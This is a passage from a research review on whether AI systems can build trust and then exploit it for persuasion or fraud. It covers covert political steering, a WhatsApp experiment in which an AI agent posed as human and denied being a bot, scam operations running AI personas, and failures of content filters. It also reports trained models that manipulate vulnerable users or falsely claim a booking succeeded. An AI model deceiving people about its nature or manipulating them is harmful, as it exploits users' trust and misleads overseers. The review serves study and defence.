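Two other trials studied the social effects of regular chatbot use: *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025). A shorter Google DeepMind study, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), tested whether personalization made 992 people feel closer to an AI adviser. Closeness depended more on repeated contact than on personalization, which suggests that an operator may not need to know much about someone to seem familiar.

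*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring persuasion. In the study, 770 Italian adults each talked with one of four AI models in four weekly sessions. Each person had the same model and topic every week: climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. After each session they rated how far the conversation had changed their opinion and how convinced they still were of their original arguments. They also said how they would split an imaginary €100 between themselves and a related charity.

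These measures could show whether influence builds up over repeated conversations, but the paper presents the dataset and doesn't report whether opinions changed. The study also had no harmless stage, because participants began discussing the topic in the first session. The models were told to point out fallacies in the person's arguments and stay on the subject, and the paper doesn't mention any position they were meant to promote. Of the 2,644 people who registered, only 814 completed all four sessions, and 770 remained after quality checks. People who enjoyed arguing with a chatbot were probably more likely to finish.

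| Study | Contact with the AI | Main outcomes | Measure of persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Every weekday for four weeks | Liking, attachment, wellbeing | Beliefs about AI consciousness |
| Fang and colleagues | Daily for four weeks | Loneliness, socializing, dependence, problematic use | None among the main outcomes |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | Daily for three weeks | Loneliness, social health, desire to connect | None among the outcomes compared |
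| Akbulut and colleagues (*Tailored to you*) | Daily for five days | Closeness, self-disclosure, regret about disclosing | Reliance on the AI's suggestions |
| Carrillo and colleagues | Weekly for four weeks | Opinion change, conviction, donation | Yes, mostly self-reported |

None of these studies had the AI build a relationship first and then argue for something else. In a seven-day scam experiment, covered in the next section, the AI did use the trust it had built.

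### Four weeks of ordinary help, then eight weeks of steering

The closest test of staged persuasion by a chatbot is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built their own AI assistant and recruited American registered voters to use it. For the first four weeks it worked as an ordinary assistant, and participants used it for tasks such as planning trips. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

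The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For 1,422 of them, the assistant began arguing against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. It could raise the subject only briefly, at most once per conversation, and only at a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or taxes. The other two groups kept the ordinary assistant for eight weeks. One of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income with a separate chatbot as part of the final survey.

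Eight weeks of hidden steering moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. If the question had been a ballot proposal, the shift from hidden steering would have been worth about 1 percentage point, and the shift from the open conversation about 21.

One reason for the difference is that the hidden arguments came up so rarely. The assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the steered group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But rarity doesn't explain the whole difference, since the estimated effect on people who received an argument because of the steering was only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier conversations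 had suggested more openings received over twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, yet were no more persuaded. The hidden arguments were also short: the text naming basic income had a median length of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Every group had used the assistant for four weeks before the steering began, so the experiment has no comparison group of new users and can't show how much those weeks added. In a separate survey, the researchers tested the same two AI models on people who hadn't used the assistant. One open conversation about basic income moved their opinions by 0.56 or 0.82 standard deviations, depending on the model, compared with 0.36 among people who had used the assistant for months. This gives no sign that familiarity helped, but the two samples came from different places, and the open conversation in the main experiment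 was with a chatbot the participants hadn't used before.

However, one result weakly suggests that prior trust makes persuasion stronger, as staged persuasion would predict. The hidden steering had an effect of 0.060 standard deviations on people who had trusted the assistant beforehand and 0.021 on the rest. This difference could easily be due to chance. People also weren't randomly assigned to trust the assistant, so those who did may have been easier to persuade for other reasons.

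Some people seem to have noticed the steering. The steered group agreed slightly more that the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them, by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and they were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it no less than the other groups did, and they used it about as much during the experiment. However, the researchers paid everyone $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, a reason to stay that followers of a Facebook page don't have. Participants had also learned from the consent form that they might see persuasive information, which may have made them more suspicious than ordinary users.

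### If facts do the work

Large experiments on single conversations suggest why a friendly first stage may add little to an argument. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 UK adults and 707 political issues, giving the models different instructions for how to persuade. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, while one told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, the most of any strategy.

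Strategies that led models to make more factual claims were generally more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This correlation is based on a small number of strategies and has wide uncertainty, so it doesn't prove that the claims caused the increase. But when researchers trained models to be more persuasive, the most effective training also increased the number of claims.

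Deep canvassing is a rapport-based technique in which canvassers listen without judging and exchange personal stories before making their case. Models told to use it were less persuasive than models given the basic instruction. But an AI model imitating the technique for a few minutes is different from a person using it on a doorstep, and neither is the same as months of contact.

Personalization also helped very little, adding an average of 0.43 points and no more than 1 point with any method. Yazan and colleagues describe a similar result from Lin and colleagues' experiments on political persuasion. The fourth experiment included people who hadn't received personalized answers and found no significant difference. Personalization had looked like the most effective strategy in an analysis of the first three experiments, but everyone in them had received personalized answers. These results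 weaken one argument for staging, that a long friendship lets the persuader learn which arguments will work. But the studies used information such as age, party and stated opinions. A partner in a private chat may learn things that matter more, such as what someone is afraid of losing.

Prior contact could still affect whether people keep listening. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, and the persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A stranger who sends somebody 25 claims about a foreign war will usually get no reply, while a friend might get nine minutes, and perhaps another nine the following week. This would be a gain in reach, so it wouldn't count toward the added effect of prior contact. It might still matter more to an operator than any gain in trust, especially since 36% to 42% of a conversation's immediate effect remained a month later.

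Friendly contact might also make people more likely to believe the speaker's facts. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. People usually can't check 25 claims during a short conversation, so they have to decide whether to trust the speaker. Source credibility should matter here, particularly when two sources contradict each other, but in these experiments people heard from only one side. If a resident reads one figure for the war's cost on the town page and another in a national newspaper, the page's eight months of reliable local news might influence which one they believe.

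The experiments by Jones and colleagues complicate this argument, since a good record helped only when people could see that it was good. Residents can easily check what the page said about market day but not its figures on the war, so an operator would need trust earned on the first kind of claim to carry over to the second. The experiments don't show whether it would, because people got feedback on the same kinds of puzzle throughout.

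### Telling people what the chatbot wants

Experiments on disclosure give a rough measure of what a persuader gains by hiding their purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, published one in August 2026. They had 1,500 UK adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it, using the facts-and-evidence instruction from Hackenburg and colleagues. The chatbot was the same for everyone, and only what participants learned about it differed:

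| What participants saw | Average shift toward the chatbot's position, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| A label saying the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| The label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made no meaningful difference, probably because at least 98% of people in every group already knew they were talking to a chatbot. Disclosing the aim cut the effect roughly in half. People who saw the full disclosure mentally argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative, and supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. They still moved 6 points toward a position they knew the chatbot was promoting. The experiment had no group without a persuasive conversation, so a little of that shift may have come from answering the same questions twice.

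The disclosure quoted the chatbot's real instructions, including one to conceal its goal, so the experiment can't separate the drop caused by learning the aim from the drop caused by learning about the deception. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose 60 issues on which earlier chatbots had been especially persuasive, so the effect in points might be smaller on other subjects.

A much vaguer warning seems to work about as well. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that operators can prompt AI models to persuade and that the models may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced opinion change by 48%. Telling people which way the model would argue didn't significantly improve on the general warning. The warnings also didn't significantly affect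 trust in generative AI overall, so people can apparently keep trusting a source in general and still discount what it says on a particular subject.

This suggests that a harmless stage may be most useful for preventing suspicion. An operator whose followers never wonder about the page's purpose might keep the half of the effect that disclosure removes. But the chatbot in the UK experiment had its full 12.6-point effect on people with no earlier contact with it, even though the researchers had presented it as outreach from a campaign. Months of harmless posts would help only where people would otherwise be suspicious, as they might be of a new account with strong opinions about a war.

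These experiments also warned people before the persuasion began. Followers of the town page would get a warning, perhaps from a neighbour or a newspaper, only after months of enjoying the photographs and some weeks of reading about the war. They might feel more betrayed than someone who had just met a chatbot, or they might defend a page they had come to like.

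## Can an AI system win trust over days and then use it?

In the closest test so far, an AI agent posing as a person chatted with volunteers for a week, and 46% of them then installed an app it recommended. Human partners following a similar plan persuaded 18%. The experiment had only 22 participants, and nobody received the request without the week of chatting. It therefore shows that an AI system can gain people's trust and then get a favour, but not how much the trust influenced their decision to install the app.

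The experiment simulated part of a romance-baiting scam, in which a fraudster builds a friendship or romance with a stranger online, then steers them into a fake investment. The scam used to be called "pig butchering", a name many researchers avoid because it dehumanizes the victims. These scams are the clearest real example of staged persuasion in private conversation, because investigators know what the fraudster wants and can easily date the switch from building trust to using it, which comes when the talk turns to money.

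### Hook, line and sinker

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) divides the scam into three stages. In the "hook", workers message large numbers of strangers, often pretending to have the wrong number. They find out who has money and who seems lonely or trusting, and drop everyone else. In the "line", they spend weeks or months becoming part of the person's daily life, with regular messages, shared interests and an invented life story in which the persona has done well from investing. In the "sinker", they introduce a fraudulent trading platform, let the person withdraw small early profits, then press for larger and larger sums.

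Between 2022 and 2025 the researchers interviewed 145 insiders from these operations and five victims. Most of the insiders were low-level workers whom traffickers had forced to run the scams, and 30 were more senior. They also worked out who did what in one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, using insiders' accounts and staffing data that the division's personnel department confirmed. They found that 87% of the staff worked on the hook and the line. The other 13% were upper management, who took the victims' money, laundered it and ran the technology.

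Most of the labour in this division went into finding and befriending people, and much of that work was scripted. One trafficking victim described copying and pasting from prepared dialogues. Other divisions may split their labour differently, but a language model could plausibly take over this kind of work.

By late 2024, AI had taken over some of the work in the line stage. All 34 insiders interviewed from then on said their operations used ChatGPT every day, mainly to polish drafts, translate messages and write replies based on the chat so far. But the researchers heard of no operation that had automated the whole stage. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, since trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a model. They also said syndicates kept the sinker stage for senior specialists because a mistake there could waste weeks of work.

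Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025), in *Victim as a Service*, observed the middle stage by having an AI decoy play the target. They gave it 37 invented personas and waited for scammers on the social networks Truth Social and Bluesky to write to it. More than 500 scammer accounts did. In one conversation, a self-described Ukrainian beautician asked after five days to move to WhatsApp, then chatted about meals and bedtimes and mentioned having read a magazine article about bitcoin. On day 12, the beautician pushed the decoy to install a trading app.

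More than half of the conversations lasted over five days. A minority included a cryptocurrency address or payment account, which typically appeared after 70 or more messages. An AI classifier found flattery, shared interests or empathy in 95.7% of the conversations, but urgency or scarcity in only 6.7%. Some scammers asked the decoy whether it had ever met any scammers, which Spokoyny and colleagues interpret as a way to make later requests look less suspicious.

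### Seven days on WhatsApp

After a small pilot, Gressel and colleagues enrolled 32 volunteers from a university community and its networks. Ten withdrew, leaving 22 people from 12 countries. Each participant had two chat partners, a person working at the university and an AI agent, and texted with each for at least 15 minutes a day for seven days. Participants believed that both partners were human and that the study was about how people form relationships online.

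Both partners followed plans based on scammers' playbooks and victims' chats, but kept the relationship platonic. The agent played either Jairam, a software engineer from Mumbai, or Ananya, a social media consultant from Delhi. For the first three days it talked about things like food, work and childhood memories. On the fourth day it pretended to be ill to win sympathy. On the fifth it mentioned that it was helping a friend improve a productivity app. On the seventh it asked the participant to download and review the app, which was harmless.

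Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the agent's messages, and GPT-4o summarized the chats. Every morning the software gave the model a fresh prompt containing the persona, the day's plan, summaries of the previous days and the last 20 messages. Other components split long replies into short bursts, added typing errors and delays, and controlled whether the agent wrote again after a silence. When the agent forgot a participant's name, an apology for being forgetful resolved the problem.

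The agent had instructions to deny being an AI. In a separate check, the researchers gave the same persona to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They asked the models questions such as "Are you a bot?" 300 times in total, and no model ever admitted to being an AI.

At the end of the week, before learning about the deception, participants rated both partners on a five-point scale. The AI scored higher on every measure. The p-values show how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large if people really trusted both partners equally:

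| Measure | Example of what participants rated | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | Whether they could confide in the partner | 0.004 |
| Connection | Whether talking to the partner made them feel less lonely | 0.020 |
| Reliableness | Whether the partner would keep a promise | 0.076 |
| Trust in online conversation | Whether they felt comfortable sharing personal details | 0.085 |
| Overall trust | Average of the scales | 0.007 |

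The evidence that people felt closer to the AI is therefore stronger than the evidence that they considered it more dependable. They also typically sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. One participant called it "a very good listener".

### About ten people against four

Of the 22 participants, about ten (46%) installed the app the AI requested and about four (18%) installed the one the human requested. Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant but don't give a p-value. Because every participant received both requests, its significance depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.03. If only three of them did, the p-value rises to 0.07, above the usual 5% threshold. The result for trust is therefore more secure than the result for compliance.

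Leaving out the ten people who withdrew may also have raised the rates. The researchers said these people lacked time or interest, but people who lose interest in chatting with strangers are probably less likely to do them favours. If all ten would have refused both requests, the rates would fall to about 31% for the AI and 13% for the human.

The human partners had six hours of training and chatted as part of their regular jobs, whereas scam workers may have months of practice and face violence if they miss their quotas. Gressel and colleagues accept that a real syndicate would probably do better. The agent could also reply within minutes throughout the day, so its advantage may have come more from availability than from conversational skill. A fraudster would benefit either way, since an AI system can supply that availability cheaply. Both models were already well behind the best ones by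 late 2026, so a newer agent might also do better.

The two partners also recommended different apps, each with its own cover story. The human recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity app, so some people may simply have preferred the productivity app. Having both partners recommend the same app to different participants would have removed this problem.

It's hard to know how the request's harmlessness affected the results. Installing a free app is much less risky than sending someone your savings. The partners had also introduced themselves as part of the study team, which gave participants a reason to trust them that no scammer has. But the study's rules prohibited participants from exchanging links, and the agent's request included one, so some people may have refused to follow it because of the rules.

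The most serious gap in this experiment as evidence about staged persuasion is that no group received the request from a stranger. If 40% of these volunteers would have installed the productivity app when Jairam asked on the first morning, the week of friendship added only about 6 percentage points. If 2% would have, it added about 44. The experiment compared two ways of spending a week with someone, so it doesn't show how much the week itself added.

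The study also doesn't show that trust caused the compliance. Participants gave their ratings at the end of the week, so doing the favour could have raised their opinion of whoever asked for it. And the published comparison is between averages, so it doesn't show whether the people who trusted the AI most were the ones who installed its app.

The agent's success at passing as human is easier to accept. Some participants had doubts during the week, but nearly all of them decided they were talking to a person. After learning that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. Some people may also have been suspicious all along without saying so, but even then the group trusted the AI more.

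### Why the filters missed it

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether commercial content filters would detect this kind of scam. For ethical reasons, they didn't send real chats to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 seven-day conversations covering only the hook and the line. Experts on these scams checked a sample. The researchers then ran each message through Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API. If a filter flagged any message, they counted the whole conversation as flagged.

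None of the three filters identified a scam. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the conversations and the other two flagged 2% or less, but every flag was a false alarm about an innocent message. One of these messages was a teasing compliment about someone's awkwardness, which the filter mistook for harassment.

The filters judged messages one at a time, and each message was harmless by itself. A fraudster can ask whether you've eaten, just as a friend would. The messages were harmful because they served a plan that didn't appear in any of them. The conversations also ended before anyone asked for money, so the filters had no fraudulent request to detect.

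Llama Guard is the most useful comparison because it flagged 97.6% of invented tax scams and 75.6% of invented online-shopping scams, where the threats or payment demands were in the text. The other two filters look mainly for abusive or harmful speech and also missed all the tax and shopping scams, so their failure on romance-baiting is weak evidence of how hard trust-building is to detect.

A detector that follows the whole conversation can catch many more scams than one that sees only part of it. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) describes a detector that keeps a running summary of who the other person claims to be, whether their story changes, and whether they have asked for secrecy or a move to another app. It caught all 83 scams in a public collection of romance frauds, on average by about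 the ninth message. A version that saw only the last six messages caught 48.2%. On a second collection covering eight kinds of scam, the full system caught 126 of 128, while the part that checks single messages caught 32 when used alone.

The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because every conversation in the romance collection was a scam, so a detector that flagged everything would also have caught all 83. Adnan and colleagues had four false alarms on 150 ordinary conversations, a rate of 2.7%. If one private conversation in a thousand were a scam (an invented figure), that rate would produce about 27 false alarms for every scam caught. The ordinary conversations came from general collections of dialogue, so the rate could be higher on a dating app, where honest strangers also flatter each other and swap phone numbers.

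Predicting when a scammer will switch from building trust to exploiting it seems harder than recognizing a scam. In *PreScam*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) turned user reports into 11,573 structured scam conversations. They found that even strong language models had only moderate success predicting a scammer's next action from the early messages.

### What a week of friendship costs

Even if trust-building works, a fraudster still has to decide whether it's worth the time. Suppose they can approach each person once, either by asking directly or by building trust first. The expected profit per person is the chance of success times the value of a success, minus the cost. Trust-building gives the higher profit when:

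**value of a success > (extra cost of building trust) ÷ (extra chance of success)**

The costs below are invented, and so is the 2% success rate for asking directly. The other two success rates come from the experiment.

| Approach | Cost per target | Chance of success | Trust-building pays if a success is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask directly | $0.10 | 2% | Not applicable |
| Human builds trust first | $20.00 | 18% | $19.90 ÷ 0.16 = about $124 |
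| AI builds trust first | $0.50 | 46% | $0.40 ÷ 0.44 = about $0.91 |

Using a human to befriend people makes sense only if each success is worth at least $124, which rules out most goals other than money or valuable information. With an AI system, a success worth a dollar is enough, so an operator might use one to befriend someone just to get a signature on a petition.

Most of the fall comes from the lower cost. If the AI succeeded only as often as the human, its threshold would still be $2.50, so this part of the argument doesn't depend on the difference between ten people and four. It depends much more on how often people say yes when asked directly, which the experiment didn't measure. If 17% of people would say yes to a stranger, the human's threshold would rise to $1,990 and the AI's to about $1.38. If 46% would say yes, trust-building would never be worth paying for.

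The formula also assumes that the fraudster is short of people to approach. A fraudster with a limited budget but no shortage of people should compare successes per dollar. With these numbers, $20 buys one week of a human's friendship, with an expected 0.18 successes, or 200 direct requests, with four successes, or 40 weeks of an AI's friendship, with about 18 successes. So a cheap AI system would still be the best choice, but a human building trust would be the worst.

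Real syndicates use humans anyway, partly because trust increases how much each victim pays. According to Spokoyny and colleagues, quicker scams return less than $2,000 per victim, while victims of slow ones lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. The formula gives the same value to a success in either kind of scam, so it understates the appeal of slow ones.

The $0.50 figure is plausible if it covers only the AI model. The decoy that Spokoyny and colleagues built cost $72.61 in model fees over a month, which would be 50 cents per conversation for about 145 conversations. But that leaves out phones, accounts and the staff who approved the first messages in each chat. Scam operations also pay for stolen identities. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers cost less than AI would, which is the opposite of the assumption in the table. At the experiment's success rates,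 an AI system would keep the lower threshold until it cost about $55 per target. If humans and AI were equally successful, the cheaper of the two would have the lower threshold.

### Fraud with AI in 2026

By 2026, some fraudsters had automated a large part of the work of befriending people. Anthropic found a China-based studio that had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and run AI personas on them, while advertising that all its users were human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per person.

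The studio had told Claude never to reveal that the personas were automated, to deflect requests for video calls, and to move through a fixed sequence of conversational stages. It recruited real people to make the video calls and mixed their profiles in with the AI ones, with about one real profile for every three AI profiles. The software also tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot. As with the content filters, the fraud wasn't visible in any single exchange, because the instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing companion. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, including some where a user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude recognized the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

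This case is strong evidence that AI personas can keep conversations going on a large scale, but weaker evidence that they can build trust and then exploit it. Users paid for messages and matches with in-app coins, so the studio earned money from the conversations and didn't need to exploit users' trust later. Anthropic doesn't report how much people spent.

A scheme that OpenAI calls "Date Bait" is closer to the three-stage pattern. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a network very likely based in Cambodia used social media ads to attract Indonesian men to a fake dating service. An AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist asked what sort of woman they wanted to meet and sent them to Telegram, where human workers and automated software continued the flirtation. After building trust, the receptionist persona handed each man to a "mentor", who used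 ChatGPT to write messages pressing him to complete increasingly expensive "missions".

The handover resembles the one insiders described to Gressel and colleagues, with automation early on and people involved once serious money was at stake. But the trust-building may have been brief. OpenAI describes scams in general as a "ping" (making contact), a "zing" (stirring up emotion) and a "sting" (taking the money), and says the first two can arrive in the same message. A promise of easy money can excite someone who has no relationship with the sender.

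OpenAI also found that another group of users, very likely in Cambodia too, posed as law firms that could recover money for people already defrauded by other scammers. They used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages, but also to make fake bar association cards. The victims had good reason to be wary of strangers, so the scammers relied on the reputation of lawyers and promised to charge nothing until they recovered the money, but then asked for fees in advance.

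In July, OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) described a third Cambodian operation, whose workers used dating personas to build trust before pitching investments in cryptocurrency and gold. The operation may have dealt with hundreds of targets. OpenAI's evidence for the scale of all these schemes comes mainly from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and OpenAI couldn't verify the losses. Scam workers may exaggerate their results to please their bosses. The cases show that fraudsters build trust before making their pitch, but none has a comparison group to measure how much the friendly stage adds.

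### Doing a favour and changing your mind

Gressel and colleagues measured whether people did a favour for their partner, not whether they changed their opinion of anything other than that partner. Someone can install an app to please a friend without believing that the app is any good. Installing it takes a minute, and the friend can remind them if they forget.

A real romance-baiting scam has to change beliefs, since nobody sends money to a trading platform they think is fake. But the victim may know about the platform only through the scammer, who controls most of the evidence. A friend's word probably counts for less on a war or universal basic income, because a person's view of these comes from years of news, conversations and party loyalty, and other people will keep arguing about them after the persona has finished.

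The results of Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla fit this explanation. Their AI assistant spent eight weeks covertly arguing about basic income, and participants moderately trusted it but barely changed their minds. However, the two experiments differ in too many ways to settle the question. Participants knew the assistant was an AI, it rarely raised the subject, and it hadn't spent a week asking about their childhoods. In the experiments described so far, no one was befriended and then asked both to do a favour and to reconsider a political view.

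Political operators can use favours too. The Internet Research Agency asked its followers to photograph protests and hand out flyers, and an AI persona could ask a new friend to share a post. The favour might later change the friend's beliefs if, as one explanation of the lawn-sign experiment suggests, people come to see themselves as supporters of a cause after doing something small for it. An operator who wants 50 people at a protest on Saturday may not need to change their beliefs. Changing how those people vote a year later would require a belief that outlasts the friendship. Gressel and colleagues' experiment ended on the day the agent made its request, so it did not measure lasting effects.

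## Could an AI system adopt the strategy without being told to?

An AI system could adopt staged persuasion without being told to, but there is no clear case of this yet. In the WhatsApp experiment, researchers wrote the agent's plan in advance. Operators of AI personas also decide where the friendly stage should lead.

A company could also drift into the strategy because it earns money by winning loyal users and then steering what they buy or think. Or a model could come up with the method while pursuing a goal, without anyone suggesting it. Experiments already show that chatbots can steer purchases within one shopping session, so the commercial incentive is real. The evidence about models acting on their own is patchier. In the most serious incident so far, a model invented people to pressure a real person, but it doesn't seem to have tried being friendly first.

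### Winning customers, then selling to them

Suppose a company spends two years making a free assistant useful and pleasant, then starts letting publishers pay for recommendations because the assistant costs more to run than it earns. The engineers may never have thought about advertising, but users have still had friendly contact followed by steering. The company resembles the charity that posts town photographs under its own name before asking for donations if it labels the paid recommendations, but is closer to the invented town page if it hides that they are paid.

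Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, note that major companies are already testing sponsored content in AI conversations, although some had called such advertising a "last resort". They ran two experiments to measure how well it works. In total, 2,012 frequent eBook readers browsed a real catalogue and chose one book to receive. The researchers had secretly picked a random fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

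Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to one of five AI models. Participants named the books they thought the system had promoted, and the last column of the table gives the average share they got right. People who noticed no promotion scored zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
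| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting sponsored books first made little difference, so most of the chatbot's influence came from its arguments. The labels and warning reduced its success rate by only 5.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, by contrast, revealing a chatbot's political aim halved its effect. People may mind being steered toward a novel less than being steered toward a policy. The political disclosure also revealed that the chatbot had been told to hide its goal.

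Hiding the chatbot's persuasive intent roughly halved its effect: the openly persuasive chatbot beat blind choice by 41 points, and the concealed one by 21. Concealment also reduced the share of people who noticed any bias from 22.3% to 14.6%. A seller who will never see the customer again would do better to persuade openly, but a company that needs its users to come back might accept the smaller effect, especially if it can repeat it at every purchase.

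The company might also see no sign that anything was wrong. All four chatbot groups, including those the chatbot was steering, were more satisfied with the experience than the search group. Participants could swap their book for $1, and those the chatbot had tried to persuade kept their books about as often as everyone else. Once the researchers explained which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion groups, from starting rates between 30% and 39%, so most people who had wanted the book still wanted it.

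But these experiments tested single conversations with a chatbot that participants had never used before. They show that steering works on new users, not whether it would work better after months of good advice. The researchers could test this by giving some participants several weeks of unsponsored recommendations before the sponsored ones begin, and comparing them with new users. Familiarity might add little where 61% of new users already take the sponsored book, and more where the promotion is concealed and the starting rate is lower.

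Longer contact could also work against the company, because a customer who reads three dull novels on its recommendation might stop taking its advice. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were as good as the others, and participants left before reading them. Real sponsors may pay for recommendations because their products don't sell well on merit.

Steering people's views is probably harder than steering their purchases, as the eight weeks of hidden arguments about basic income suggest. Someone choosing between two unfamiliar thrillers rarely has a long-held opinion to overcome.

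### What a model would need

A model that found staged persuasion for itself wouldn't need a secret agenda. Someone might tell an AI agent to raise as much money as possible for a museum, and the agent might work out that befriending wealthy people first gets larger donations. The goal would be the museum's and the method the model's. A stranger possibility is a model that pursues an aim nobody gave it. In either case, four things would make the strategy possible or likely:

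- a goal that extends beyond one conversation, so that there is a reason to give up influence today for more next month
- memory, or some other way to recognize the same person later
- the ability to plan around a person's state of mind, for instance by judging when they are ready
- training that has rewarded influence with a delayed payoff

The last of these isn't strictly necessary, because a capable model might reason its way to the strategy without having been rewarded for it. People have written about confidence tricks for centuries, and models are trained on much of that writing.

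### Memory that encourages agreement

Memory is the easiest of these to find in ordinary products. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *PersistBench* that assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude keep facts from past conversations as short written notes. The software typically adds these notes to the model's instructions when a new conversation starts, so an assistant can recognize a returning user and know what they care about.

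*PersistBench* tests whether such notes distort a model's answers. It contains 500 invented cases, each combining 4 to 16 notes with a new question. In 200 of them, the question calls for a neutral, factual answer, but the notes record something about the user's beliefs or identity that might lead the model to agree with the user. In a hypothetical case of this kind, the notes might describe a self-taught investor who thinks spreading risk is cowardly and now asks how people usually divide a pension among investments. Another AI model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for inappropriate influence from the notes, and a score of 3 or more counted as a failure.

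The median failure rate among 18 models was 97%. It was 53% in another 200 cases, which tested whether notes about one part of a person's life intruded on an unrelated question. Pulipaka and colleagues generated the cases with a search program that favoured combinations of notes and questions on which models failed, then kept those that models not used in the search also failed. The rates therefore show that the weakness is widespread, but they don't measure how often a user would meet it in everyday use.

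Sycophancy, or agreeing with people, can resemble how many personas began, by affirming an audience's identity. The *PersistBench* cases that invited a model to validate someone's identity produced the most sycophantic answers. The persona's operator affirms identity on purpose, whereas the assistant does it because a note about the user has influenced its answer. But a model that always agrees moves toward the user's opinion and won't argue for anything of its own, so sycophancy could supply the first stage of staged persuasion without the second. *PersistBench* doesn't test whether users trust an agreeable assistant more.

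### Persuading without working out what someone thinks

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can find out what someone knows and wants, then plan around it. The experiments used a game with three policy proposals, A, B and C, in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose A. The persuader knows all nine relevant facts about the proposals. The target lacks four of them and at first prefers C, but would choose B if it knew all nine. It chooses A only if the persuader reveals two particular facts and withholds others.

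In one version of the game, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, while in the other it had to find out by asking. The target in the first experiment was a simple program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and ignored rhetoric, so the persuader could win only by revealing the right facts.

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did very well when it had access to what the target knew and valued, but no better than chance when it had to ask for that information. Human persuaders did moderately well in both versions. When people replaced the original targets, o3 persuaded them better than human persuaders did, although the advantage was significant only when o3 had access to what they knew and valued. In one of those experiments, the targets acted on their own values and the researchers measured whether their real beliefs changed.

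So a model can be persuasive without being good at this kind of planning, which fits the finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that factual claims seem to account for much of the persuasive effect. Staged persuasion might still require such planning, because the persuader has to judge when a friendship is strong enough to make a request, and misjudging this could end the friendship. The agent in the WhatsApp experiment didn't have to make that judgment because it followed a calendar that people had written. Without one, a model would have to plan the timing itself or get it right by chance.

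The result may already be out of date. o3 came out in April 2025 and is several generations old, and newer models are much better at multi-step planning. Relying on this weakness as a safeguard would be unwise.

### What training rewards

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence that training can produce manipulation nobody asked for. Some of the models trained to get good ratings from simulated users learned to encourage harmful habits in users who would rate them well for it, or to claim that a booking had gone through when it hadn't. When only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved normally with everyone else. Adding safety training or filtering the training data with another AI model sometimes helped, but sometimes led to subtler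 manipulation.

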